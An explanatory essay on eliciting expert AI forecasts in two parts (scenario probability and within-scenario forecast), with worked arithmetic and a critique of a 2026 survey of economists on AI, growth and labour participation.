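# Asking Experts What a Model Implies and How Likely the Model Is: Two-Part Elicitation of AI Forecasts

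## Two questions inside one forecast

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject well for probabilities or estimates that data alone cannot supply. Researchers use it for earthquakes, air pollution, and artificial intelligence, where there are few past cases of AI development to count. A survey typically asks for one number per outcome. That number combines the expert's judgment of how AI development is likely to go with their judgment of how likely the outcome is if development goes that way. Two-part elicitation asks for each judgment separately.

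Two hypothetical experts each give a 20% probability that AI will push unemployment in some large country above 15% before 2036. Both have in mind two accounts of AI development. In the fast-progress account, AI systems take over most of the research that improves AI, and progress speeds up. In the slow-progress account, that does not happen.

| | Probability that progress is fast | Probability of the outcome if fast | Probability of the outcome if slow | Overall |
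|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Expert B | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

For Expert A the sum is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. For Expert B it is 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.192 + 0.008 = 0.20. Expert A doubts that progress will be fast but expects mass unemployment if it is fast. Expert B is fairly confident of fast progress and thinks employers will mostly be slow to use the technology.

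A survey that recorded only the last column would show perfect agreement. But if both experts learned that progress is fast, Expert A's forecast would rise from 20% to 80%, while Expert B's would rise only to 24%. If they learned that progress is slow, they would nearly agree, at 5% and 4%. If each instead kept their views on consequences but adopted the other's view of how likely fast progress is, Expert A's forecast would rise to 65% and Expert B's would fall to 8%.

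### Terms and arithmetic

A *model* is a stated account of how some part of the world works that gives a probability for the outcome or helps an expert to give one. A *scenario* is a described state of the world, such as rapid AI progress by 2030, and does not itself give a probability for the outcome. The *within-model probability* is the probability of the outcome assuming the model or scenario holds (0.80 for Expert A in the fast case). The *model credence* is the probability the expert gives that the model or scenario holds. The *all-things-considered forecast* is the expert's single probability for the outcome, without assuming that any particular model or scenario holds.

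Survey researchers also call that last figure the unconditional forecast. It includes the respondent's beliefs about AI, though the name can be misread to mean that AI is left out. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups for unconditional forecasts of the American economy, which were meant to reflect everything the respondents believed about AI and about other trends and shocks.

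The law of total probability ties these quantities together. For an outcome O and models M₁, M₂ and so on,

P(O) = P(M₁) × P(O | M₁) + P(M₂) × P(O | M₂) + …

where P(O | M₁) is the probability of O given M₁. The law holds only if the models exclude one another and between them cover every case. Fast and slow progress pass that test because the slow account is simply the denial of the fast one. Real lists of models often fail it. Suppose that Expert A gave 0.2 to fast progress, 0.7 to slow progress, and 0.1 to something that neither account describes. The two listed models would contribute 0.195, and the unlisted remainder could add anything from 0 to 0.1, so the overall forecast could lie anywhere between 19.5% and 29.5%. A catch-all option ("none of these") restores the sum on paper, although it leaves the expert to state a probability for the outcome in a world that nobody has described.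 That is the problem of misspecification, where the correct model is not on the list, and the make-up of the list can itself sway the credences people report. Overlap causes the opposite trouble: if two listed models can both hold, the sum counts the cases where they do twice.

With two models, any three of the four numbers in a row of the table determine the fourth, as long as neither credence is zero and the two within-model probabilities differ. But two people can share two of the numbers and disagree on the others. *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, a guide to a question format on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example involving the search engine Bing and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Two forecasters could agree on how likely Bing is to gain market share and how likely Alphabet's value is to collapse, but disagree about how the two are related. One might give the collapse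 a 35% chance if Bing gains share and 5% if it does not, while the other gives it 20% either way. If both think Bing has a 50% chance of gaining share, both forecast a 20% chance of collapse.

An interviewer who collects all the numbers separately can run a *coherence check* to test whether they fit together. Ought, in its *Conditional Series*, gave this as one reason for posting conditional questions on Metaculus. It is less clear what to do when the check fails. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who first puts an outcome at about 10%, then considers how likely it would be if a related event did or did not happen, and finds that the parts combine to 13%. Molly doesn't force the numbers to agree, because the gap suggests that considering the event changed the expert's mind. That is a fair interpretation if the expert has only begun to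 think about the subject, but carelessness is an equally good explanation if the expert has thought about it for years. The interviewer can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right.

### Models that contain a probability, and scenarios that do not

Experts A and B can differ about the fast case only because the fast-progress account describes where AI research is going but not how employers respond. Some models leave no such gap. *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, by Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, uses "model" in this strict sense, to mean a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Examples include a climate model that assigns a probability to each long-run temperature response to carbon dioxide, and a computer simulation of AI progress in which the outcome occurs in 300 of every 1,000 runs.

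With a model like that, the within-model answer needs no judgment. The reason is a rule that the philosopher David Lewis stated in 1980 and named the Principal Principle. In plain words: if you know the chance of something, and know nothing else that bears on whether it happens, be exactly as confident as the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, gives the formula as

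C(p | Ch(p) = x and E) = x

where C is a reasonable person's initial credence, p the outcome, Ch(p) its chance and E the background evidence. To suppose that the simulation is correct is to suppose that the chance is 30%, and so the answer within the model is 30%. Anyone who can read the output can supply it.

E may not include information about the outcome that bypasses the chance. Someone who has already seen the coin land should not say 50%, and the same applies to an expert who knows from a friend at an AI company that the event has already happened. Philosophers have since amended the rule to handle odd futures that, if they came about, would mean the present chances had been different. According to the encyclopedia, the amended rule reduces to the original for most particular events.

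Experts tend to adjust a model's number instead of reporting it. If a simulation gives 30%, for example, an expert might answer 20% because the simulation ignores regulation. That may be an excellent all-things-considered forecast, but it is wrong as a within-model answer, because doubt about regulation is doubt about the model and belongs in the model credence. An expert who lowers the 30% to 20% and also gives the model a low credence has counted the same doubt twice.

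An expert given a scenario still has to judge what it implies for growth. In the rapid scenario that Karger and colleagues wrote for their survey, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely it was used, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. The scenario doesn't determine the probability of any growth rate, so two economists can read it correctly, accept all of it, and still give very different growth forecasts.

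Aydogan and colleagues also point out that someone who consults several experts can treat each expert's probability as a rival model. That person then faces *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which probabilities apply, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known. A minister who hears only "20%" from both Expert A and Expert B will think there is no ambiguity to worry about, even though the full rows of the table show a great deal of it.

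### Three readings of "given the model"

An expert can read the phrase "given rapid progress" in more than one way. She can suppose that rapid progress is in fact coming, imagine learning that it has come, or imagine that somebody brings it about.

English grammar marks part of the difference. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) uses a familiar pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case, the indicative "didn't" tells us to consider what we would believe if we learned that the supposition was true. In the second, the subjunctive "hadn't" tells us to consider how things would stand if an "ideal intervention" had made it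 true.

The standard rule for the indicative is conditionalization, which discards every possibility in which the supposition is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, so that P(O | M) = P(O and M) / P(M). The standard rule for the subjunctive is imaging, another of Lewis's proposals, which moves the probability of each possibility in which the supposition is false to the most similar possibility in which the supposition is true.

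The two rules give different numbers in an AI example where the scenario is rapid AI progress by 2030 and the outcome is a serious AI accident by 2035. An expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the leading governments will scrap their safety rules as they race one another. She gives rapid progress an 80% chance if they scrap the safety rules and a 20% chance if they keep them. If progress is rapid, she gives the accident a 50% chance without the safety rules and a 10% chance with them.

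If she supposes that rapid progress is coming, she should infer that it is probably coming because the rules have gone. The probability that they have gone rises from 50% to 80%, and her answer is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. If instead somebody brings rapid progress about, for instance by a lucky technical discovery, she learns nothing about governments from that. The probability that the rules have gone stays at 50%, and her answer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%. The 12-point difference arises entirely because the race between governments causes both rapid progress and accidents.

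Her forecast after learning of rapid progress would depend on what else she had learned. If she learned only that fact, Bayesian updating would give 42%, the same figure she gives when supposing it. But by 2030 she would also know whether the rules had gone, and her forecast would be either 50% or 10%. Her 42% today is the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each is given rapid progress, so a later forecast of 50% would not contradict it.

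Writers on prediction markets have debated the difference between supposing that a condition holds and making it hold. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* attacks the proposal to make decisions with conditional markets, in which traders get their money back unless a given condition comes true. Imagine such a market on nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders will consider the danger of the zone itself, but they will also infer that a president who gives that order is more likely to do other dangerous things, and the price will reflect both. The market estimates P(A | B), while the decision-maker wants P(A | do(B)), where "do" marks an action. Anders_H had made the general point in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. Robin Hanson, who proposed such markets, replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on randomly made decisions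 solve the problem. This works because a random choice has no cause in common with the outcome. But nobody can decide at random whether AI progress will be rapid, so an elicitor who wants the effect of an action has to ask for it explicitly.

The word "suppose" does not settle the reading either, because researchers use it differently and survey respondents presumably don't know their definitions. Bonanno's *Supposing and learning* uses "supposing that A" only for reasoning about what would be the case if A were true, which is close to the subjunctive, and contrasts it with learning A from a reliable source. Eva and colleagues allow both indicative and subjunctive supposing.

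Even when a question is perfectly worded, people may also have trouble reasoning from a supposition. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether people who suppose a fact reach the same probabilities as people who learn it. In one experiment, Princeton students estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a particular swing state in the 1992 election. One group of 20 first watched the experimenter look up Clinton's result in another state, a second group of 20 only supposed that result, and a third group heard nothing about another state. The learners' average answer was 0.64, while the supposers' was 0.53, close to the third group's 0.51. Supposing did little for accuracy either. On a penalty score where lower is better and always answering 0.5 earns 0.25, the supposers averaged 0.25 and the learners 0.18. In two further experiments, with cards showing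 an animal and a colour, supposers and learners gave nearly equal answers on average, but the supposers' answers were further from the true proportions.

These were small groups of undergraduates giving quick answers, and the comparison was between different people, so the size of the effect may not carry over to specialists who spend hours on a question. The direction of the effect is still a concern for two-part elicitation, because an expert who doesn't reason as if the model were true will give a within-model probability close to their all-things-considered one, and their answers will understate real differences between models. A coherence check can catch some of these errors. If Expert A had answered 24% for the fast case and kept the other numbers the same, the parts would have summed to about 9%, well below the stated forecast of 20%.

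### What people do with the separate answers

Asking the two questions separately can help show what a disagreement is about. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of the latter forecasters with strong track records. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Yet both groups expected AI to beat humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. The more than hundredfold gap in their forecasts of catastrophe therefore had to come from something other than doubt that powerful AI would arrive.

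The groups disagreed about the course of AI as well as its dangers. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The scenario "Powerful AI by 2100" was broad enough for both groups to accept while picturing very different centuries. With a narrower scenario, such as AI in charge by 2060, part of the same dispute would have appeared as a difference in how likely each group thought the scenario was. Whether a disagreement shows up in the probability of a scenario or in the forecasts of what would follow from it therefore depends partly on how the elicitor defines the scenario.

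Some disagreements cannot be captured by a shared list of models. Molly observes that people often think with different basic concepts, so two questions that look redundant to one forecaster are both essential to another. She suggests that each person assign probabilities to the other's questions, and that they use those probabilities as the starting point for their debate.

Recording the parts separately also helps with updating. Suppose new evidence is twice as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow, and has no other bearing on unemployment. Expert A's credence in fast progress rises from 20% to 33%, and the forecast rises from 20% to 30%. Expert B's credence rises from 80% to 89%, but the forecast rises only from 20% to about 22%. Anyone who had recorded the parts in advance could work out both revisions without going back to the experts, but nobody could do so from the two original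 forecasts of 20% alone.

Planners need the parts for a different reason. The *Conference Report* describes how economists and other experts at the Threshold 2030 conference worked through the economic consequences of three scenarios of AI capability by 2030, ranging from modest improvements on existing systems to general agents that outperform humans at all cognitive labour. Such an exercise doesn't need model credences if the aim is to have a plan ready for each case, but it does once planners must divide money among the plans. Karger and colleagues likewise write that the best policy depends on both the pace of technological change and its economic consequences. A government that believed Expert A would draft an emergency unemployment scheme now and watch closely for signs of fast progress, since those signs would raise the danger fourfold. One that believed Expert B would gain little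 from watching, because the danger is already nearly as high as it would be after such signs appeared.

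## A survey of economists on AI and growth

Karger and colleagues asked economists for every number in a row like Expert A's: how likely AI progress is to be slow, moderate or rapid, what would happen to growth and work in each case, and what they expect overall. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and hardly at all about how fast AI will advance. The answers support the claim that views on the pace of AI up to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. They are weaker evidence that views on AI's economic effects explain the rest, because economists also disagree about trade, ageing and immigration.

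### Respondents and questions

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (about 3%) finished. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, the researchers were left with 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", of whom 27 worked in the AI industry and 25 on AI policy at think tanks and similar bodies. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. Among the economists, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent.

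The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, for between five and ten hours, while members of the public received a flat $30, later $40. The best written reasoning also won prizes, with ten of $500 for experts, two of $500 for superforecasters and twenty of $100 for the public. Nobody earned more for accurate forecasts. Rewarding accuracy would have been awkward because some of the outcomes won't be known until 2050 and at most one of the three scenarios will happen.

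In the questionnaire, as printed in the appendix, the scenarios come before the economic questions. All three describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. With rapid progress, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and it can do years of research in months or days.

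Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to get the most votes from a panel of experts asked, at the end of 2030, which one best matched the world. The panel has to pick one of the three, so the list needs no catch-all. Before answering, respondents saw how an earlier group of experts, on average, expected such a panel's votes to divide: 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. Seeing these figures may have pulled some answers towards them. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%, but their average for slow progress was much higher than the earlier group's.

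Respondents forecast the annualized percentage change in real GDP, the economy's output after inflation, from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030 and from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. For each period they gave an "unconditional forecast" and a "forecast assuming" slow, moderate and rapid progress. "Assuming" could mean either supposing that the scenario holds or imagining that somebody brings it about. For the unconditional and rapid cases, respondents gave a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, which mark the low and high ends of what they thought likely. For slow and moderate progress they gave only the median. The instructions told anyone who thought the question might become meaningless, for example because human economic activity had ceased, to enter −100%.

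A second question with the same layout asked about the labour force participation rate, the share of the civilian population aged 16 and over that is working or looking for work. Other questions covered topics such as productivity, unemployment, wealth inequality and household income.

### Putting the parts back together

The table gives the economists' answers. The scenario probabilities are averages across economists, and the forecasts are medians. The recombined row is the sum of each scenario's forecast multiplied by its probability.

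| | Probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, start of 2030 | Participation, start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Recombined | | 2.5% | 2.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Stated unconditional forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

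For growth in 2045–49, the probability-weighted sum is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.14 × 3.5 = 2.59, compared with a stated forecast of 2.5. The gap is smaller for 2025–29, and the largest gap is 0.7 points, for participation in 2050.

These sums help explain what Karger and colleagues call an apparent tension. The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, yet their unconditional growth forecast of 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% a year by which the American economy grew in the five years before the survey period. The researchers explain this by citing the economists' written reasons, mainly how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and obstacles to growth such as trade wars and an ageing population. The table shows where those reasons affect the forecast. Most of the 61.4% belongs to moderate progress, under which the economists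 expect growth of only 2.6% by 2030. They expect rapid progress to add more, but give it a probability of only 14%.

Neither the close fit nor the looser fit on participation settles whether the economists were coherent. The law of total probability applies to one person's beliefs, and its counterpart for quantities such as growth applies to means. Every forecast in the table comes from two steps that do not preserve the law: each economist reported the median of their own beliefs, and the researchers then took the median across economists.

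The median across people can break this rule even when each person follows it perfectly. An example with three invented economists shows how, assuming for simplicity that their growth forecasts are means.

| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | 0.2 | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Economist 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Economist 3 | 0.2 | 8% | 2% | 3.2% |
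| Group figure | 0.3 (mean) | 4% (median) | 2% (median) | 3.0% (median) |

Recombining the group figures gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6%, well below the group's overall forecast of 3.0%, even though no economist has made a mistake. Using means throughout still leaves a mismatch. The mean forecast under rapid progress is 5%, so recombining gives 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9%, while the mean overall forecast is 2.8%. These differ because the economist who gives rapid progress the highest probability expects less growth from it than the average.

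A median forecast can also hide the chance that an economist gives to a boom. Suppose she gives a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which case she expects growth of about 10%. Otherwise she expects about 2.3%, and her uncertainty in either case has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The mean of her beliefs is 3.4%, but the median is only about 2.6%, because a 14% chance of very high growth hardly moves the median. She could therefore report an unconditional forecast close to the historical trend and still believe that AI might transform the economy. Readers who take the survey's 2.5% as the growth that economists expect on average could underestimate the weight some of them put on a boom.

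The AI experts' probabilities were close to the economists' (38.1% slow, 45.9% moderate, 16.1% rapid), and their median forecasts for growth in 2045–49 were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. Weighting those medians by the probabilities gives 3.7%, but the group's median unconditional forecast was 3.0%. The AI experts' forecasts were also much more skewed than the economists', with a quarter of them expecting growth of 10% or more under rapid progress, so the use of medians could by itself produce such a gap. Confusion among respondents could also produce it, and distinguishing the two explanations requires each person's answers.

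### Coherence checks on individual respondents

Karger and colleagues checked whether each respondent's scenario probabilities summed to one and whether the forecasts under the scenarios were consistent with the unconditional forecast. Even when the forecasts are medians, the unconditional forecast cannot lie above all the scenario forecasts or below all of them. For example, someone who forecasts growth of 2%, 2.5% and 3% under the three scenarios cannot consistently forecast 3.5% overall, whatever the shape of her probability distributions.

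When a check flagged an answer, the researchers wrote to the respondent to invite a revision, and they used the revised forecasts in all their results. If the respondent made no revision, the researchers kept or deleted the forecast depending on which check it had failed. They report that this process changed the group forecasts only slightly.

That is reassuring about the group figures, but we still can't tell which of a respondent's judgments was wrong. The person who gave 3.5% overall can pass the check by lowering that figure or by raising the forecast for rapid progress, and the two changes imply different opinions about AI. A respondent in a hurry will presumably change whichever number is easiest. Molly's expert, whose parts came to 13% against a first guess of 10%, had the same choice.

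In a later, stricter test, the researchers fitted a full probability distribution to each respondent's three percentiles for both the unconditional case and the rapid case. They used a normal distribution (a bell curve) for GDP growth and other standard distributions for quantities that cannot go below zero or above 100%. Respondents had given only medians for slow and moderate progress, so the researchers could not fit distributions to those scenarios directly. Instead, they merged the two scenarios into one and calculated its mean and variance by subtraction.

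Let p be the respondent's probability of rapid progress. Write m and s² for the mean and variance of the unconditional forecast, m_R and s_R² for those under rapid progress, and m_S and s_S² for those in the merged slow-or-moderate case. If the respondent is coherent, then

m = p × m_R + (1 − p) × m_S

s² = p × s_R² + (1 − p) × s_S² + p × (m_R − m)² + (1 − p) × (m_S − m)²

Everything except m_S and s_S² is known, so the first equation gives m_S and the second then gives s_S². Sometimes the second equation gives the merged scenario a negative variance, which is impossible. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 30% chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points for growth in that case, but gives the unconditional forecast a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Uncertainty within the rapid scenario alone contributes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the overall variance, which is more than the total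 of 0.8² = 0.64 implied by the respondent's unconditional forecast.

The main text reports that 11% to 21% of economists' distributions failed in this way, depending on the question and date. The appendix's breakdown by question gives lower figures for economists, from 5.7% to 15.6%, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. In the same breakdown, superforecasters did about as well as economists, AI experts did worse on most questions, and the public did worst, with failure rates of 22% to 42%. Karger and colleagues note that a failure may reflect either incoherent beliefs or a badly fitting curve. The curve could well be the cause in some cases. The economists' median percentiles for growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%, and a symmetric curve cannot match all three because the top figure is further from the middle one than the bottom figure is.

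A likely cause is that people picture a normal future when asked for an unconditional forecast, and remember how strange things could get only when asked to assume rapid progress. Their unconditional range is then too narrow to include the possibilities they describe a few lines later in the questionnaire.

### Splitting the variance

After dropping the failed distributions, the researchers asked how much of the spread in the forecasts came from disagreement about the pace of AI and how much from disagreement about what would follow. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, suits this question because it can be split into parts that add up to the total.

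The method imagines drawing a forecast in three steps. First draw a scenario, using the group's average probabilities. Then draw an economist, favouring those who gave that scenario a higher probability. Finally draw a growth rate from that economist's distribution for that scenario. With Y for the growth rate, R for whether the scenario is rapid, I for the economist, E for an average and V for a variance, the formula is

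V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

The four terms, from left to right, measure

- each economist's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is fixed;
- disagreement between economists about growth once the scenario is fixed;
- each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen;
- disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen.

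The appendix works through a case with two hypothetical forecasters, here called Ann and Ben. Ann gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if not. Ben gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if not. Both put the standard deviation of growth at 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

Their average probability of rapid progress is 25%. Ann supplied 0.4 of the 0.5 that their two probabilities sum to, so her growth forecast for that scenario gets 80% of the weight, and the pooled forecast is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other scenario her forecast gets 40% of the weight, and the pooled forecast is 2.24%. The 5.36-point gap between scenarios contributes 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39 to the variance, or 89% of the total of 6.05.

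Most of that 89% is uncertainty Ann and Ben share about which scenario will happen. If both had said 25%, the whole 5.39 would be shared uncertainty. The part due to disagreement is 0.65, or 11% of the total, which is the variance of their two probabilities (0.0225) multiplied by the squared gap. Their disagreement about growth within each scenario adds only 0.19, or 3%. Ann and Ben therefore disagree mainly about whether rapid progress is coming.

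Real economists gave the opposite result. The table shows the percentage of total variance that each part accounts for.

| Economists' forecasts | Own uncertainty, scenario fixed | Disagreement, scenario fixed | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
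| Participation, 2050 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 80.1 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 79.0 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty each economist reports. Karger and colleagues also compare the two kinds of disagreement, which account for 16.1% and 0.3% of the variance in forecasts of 2030 growth. The same kind of disagreement is also the larger one among the AI experts, superforecasters and public.

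The 0.3% is small mainly because the economists expect growth to differ little between the scenarios. In the formula, disagreement about the scenario is the variance of the economists' probabilities multiplied by the squared gap between the pooled forecasts. The published shares imply that this gap is only about one percentage point for growth in 2030. Suppose two people agree that rapid progress would add one point to growth, but one gives it a 5% chance and the other 20%. Their mean forecasts then differ by 0.15 points. If they agreed that it would add 27 points, their forecasts would differ by about four points. Given the economists' actual spread of probabilities, and assuming disagreement within scenarios stayed the same, the gap would have to be around seven points for disagreement about the scenario to match the 16.1%.

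### The dispute with Cunningham

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 post on forecasts of AI and growth. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly over how capable AI would become, and much less over how fast firms would adopt it or how well its output could substitute for human services.

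Karger's team acknowledge that the published literature partly fits this view. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which growth accelerates without limit. Yet the two sides broadly agree on the economic mechanisms and apply them to very different AI systems.

The two findings can both be right about different people. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, a figure that appears in the literature, the scenarios differ so much that the probability of rapid progress matters a great deal. Few of the 69 economists think that way, though the researchers concede that their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the industry.

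Some evidence for the researchers' side doesn't depend on fitted curves. The economists and the AI experts gave rapid progress similar average probabilities, 14.0% and 16.1%, but if it happened, the economists expected 3.5% growth in 2045–49 and the AI experts expected 5.3%. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had slightly higher unconditional growth forecasts, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with those of the other economists. When a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the economists' median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the full survey, but their median unconditional growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%.

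The decomposition itself rests on several assumptions, and they don't all fail in the same direction.

**Merging slow and moderate progress.** The economists disagreed far more about the probability of slow progress, where the middle half of their answers ran from 16.8% to 60%, than about that of rapid progress, where it ran from 6.7% to 20%. When the researchers merge the slow and moderate scenarios, two economists who disagree only about which of those two is more likely are treated as agreeing about the scenario. If that disagreement leads them to forecast different growth, the formula counts the difference as disagreement about growth within a given scenario.

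The economists' medians for 2030 growth under slow and moderate progress are 0.6 points apart. If their probabilities of slow progress have a standard deviation of about 30 points, a rough calculation puts the variance of the hidden disagreement at about 0.6² × 0.3² = 0.03, a little over 1% of the total. So the merger probably hides several times as much disagreement about the pace of AI as the 0.3% that the researchers report. Even if all of it were counted as disagreement about pace, the 16.1% would fall only to about 15%, and the order of the two shares would not change.

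Each scenario combines research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may still imagine different abilities, for instance if one doubts that robotics will advance as described. The "rapid" scenario also has no upper limit, so one may imagine AI that barely meets the description and the other AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues accept that either difference would be counted as disagreement about economics when it is really about AI, and that this would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the effect was small because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This addresses the concern about different abilities better than the concern about the missing upper limit.

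The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the five years ending at the beginning of 2030. Rapid progress could come entirely in the last few months of 2030 and satisfy the scenario without affecting the growth figure. Economists who assume rapid progress may therefore give different growth forecasts because they expect it to happen at different times.

The problem is worse for 2050 because the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI after 2030. One economist may assume slow progress to 2030 and superhuman AI by 2040, while another assumes slow progress to 2030 and very little afterward. They disagree about AI in Cunningham's sense, but the formula counts the whole difference between their forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. For labour force participation, disagreement within a scenario rises from 11.6% of the variance in 2030 to 39.7% in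 2050. We can't tell from the survey how much of that rise comes from differing views of AI after 2030.

**Fitted and discarded distributions.** The fit fails when a respondent gives rapid progress a high probability and expects its consequences to be extreme or very uncertain, but keeps the unconditional range narrow. Dropping those respondents probably removes some of the people for whom the scenarios matter most. This can't matter much for economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, since the appendix shows that 7% of those distributions were dropped. The public's results deserve less trust, since 38% were dropped for the same question.

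To stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the pooled variance, the researchers capped growth at 10% and set a floor of 45% for labour force participation. A respondent who expects 30% growth therefore counts the same as one who expects 10%. The cap shrinks both the gap between scenarios and the disagreement within the rapid scenario, and it isn't obvious which shrinks more. For economists, the floor matters more than the cap, because about 14% of their pooled distribution for participation in 2050 under rapid progress lies below 45%.

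A further problem is that the researchers' abstract attributes the disagreement to the "economic effects of highly capable AI systems". Of the 16.1% for growth in 2030, 10.5 points come from the slow-or-moderate case and only 5.6 from the rapid one. The economists do disagree more about growth in the rapid case, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points in their expected growth rates, compared with 0.5 in the slow-or-moderate case. The rapid case contributes less to the total partly because they give it a low probability.

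Economists can also disagree within a scenario for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose one forecasts 1.5% growth under slow progress and 2.5% under rapid progress, while another forecasts 2.5% and 3.5%. Both expect rapid progress to add one percentage point. Their forecasts may differ by a point in each scenario because one economist expects much less immigration. The decomposition would still count this as disagreement within a scenario, and the researchers would attribute it to AI's economic effects. It would be fairer to calculate the difference between each respondent's rapid and slow forecasts and see how widely those differences vary. The survey data allow this because every respondent gave a median for both scenarios.

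### Reading the gap between scenarios as an effect of AI

Karger and colleagues also use the scenarios to estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate. Under rapid progress, the economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62% in February 2026 to 55.0% in 2050, a drop of 7 points. Under slow progress they expect 59.2%, a drop of 2.8 points, which the researchers put down to ageing and other causes unrelated to AI. The remaining 4.2 points, applied to a population of about 270 million, is about 11 million people. The researchers round this to 10 million and, in the abstract, describe it as the part of the decline "attributable to AI".

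According to a footnote, however, worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in ways that go beyond AI's capabilities, so the gap measures the effect of moving from one scenario to the other, not a cleanly identified causal effect of AI. One such difference would be the race between governments that caused both rapid progress and accidents. Rapid progress might also be more likely in a country with loose labour laws or heavy investment in automation, either of which could lower participation by pushing people out of work, whatever AI could do. Even in the slow scenario, AI does half of the day-long freelance software jobs, so the gap doesn't measure the difference from a world without AI.

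The estimate is also sensitive to the weights. Without them, the economists' median for participation in 2050 under rapid progress is 58.0% instead of 55.0%, so the drop from today would be 4 points rather than 7. The researchers correctly point out that this difference is well within the range of uncertainty the economists gave, but a headline of 10 million lost jobs doesn't show that range.

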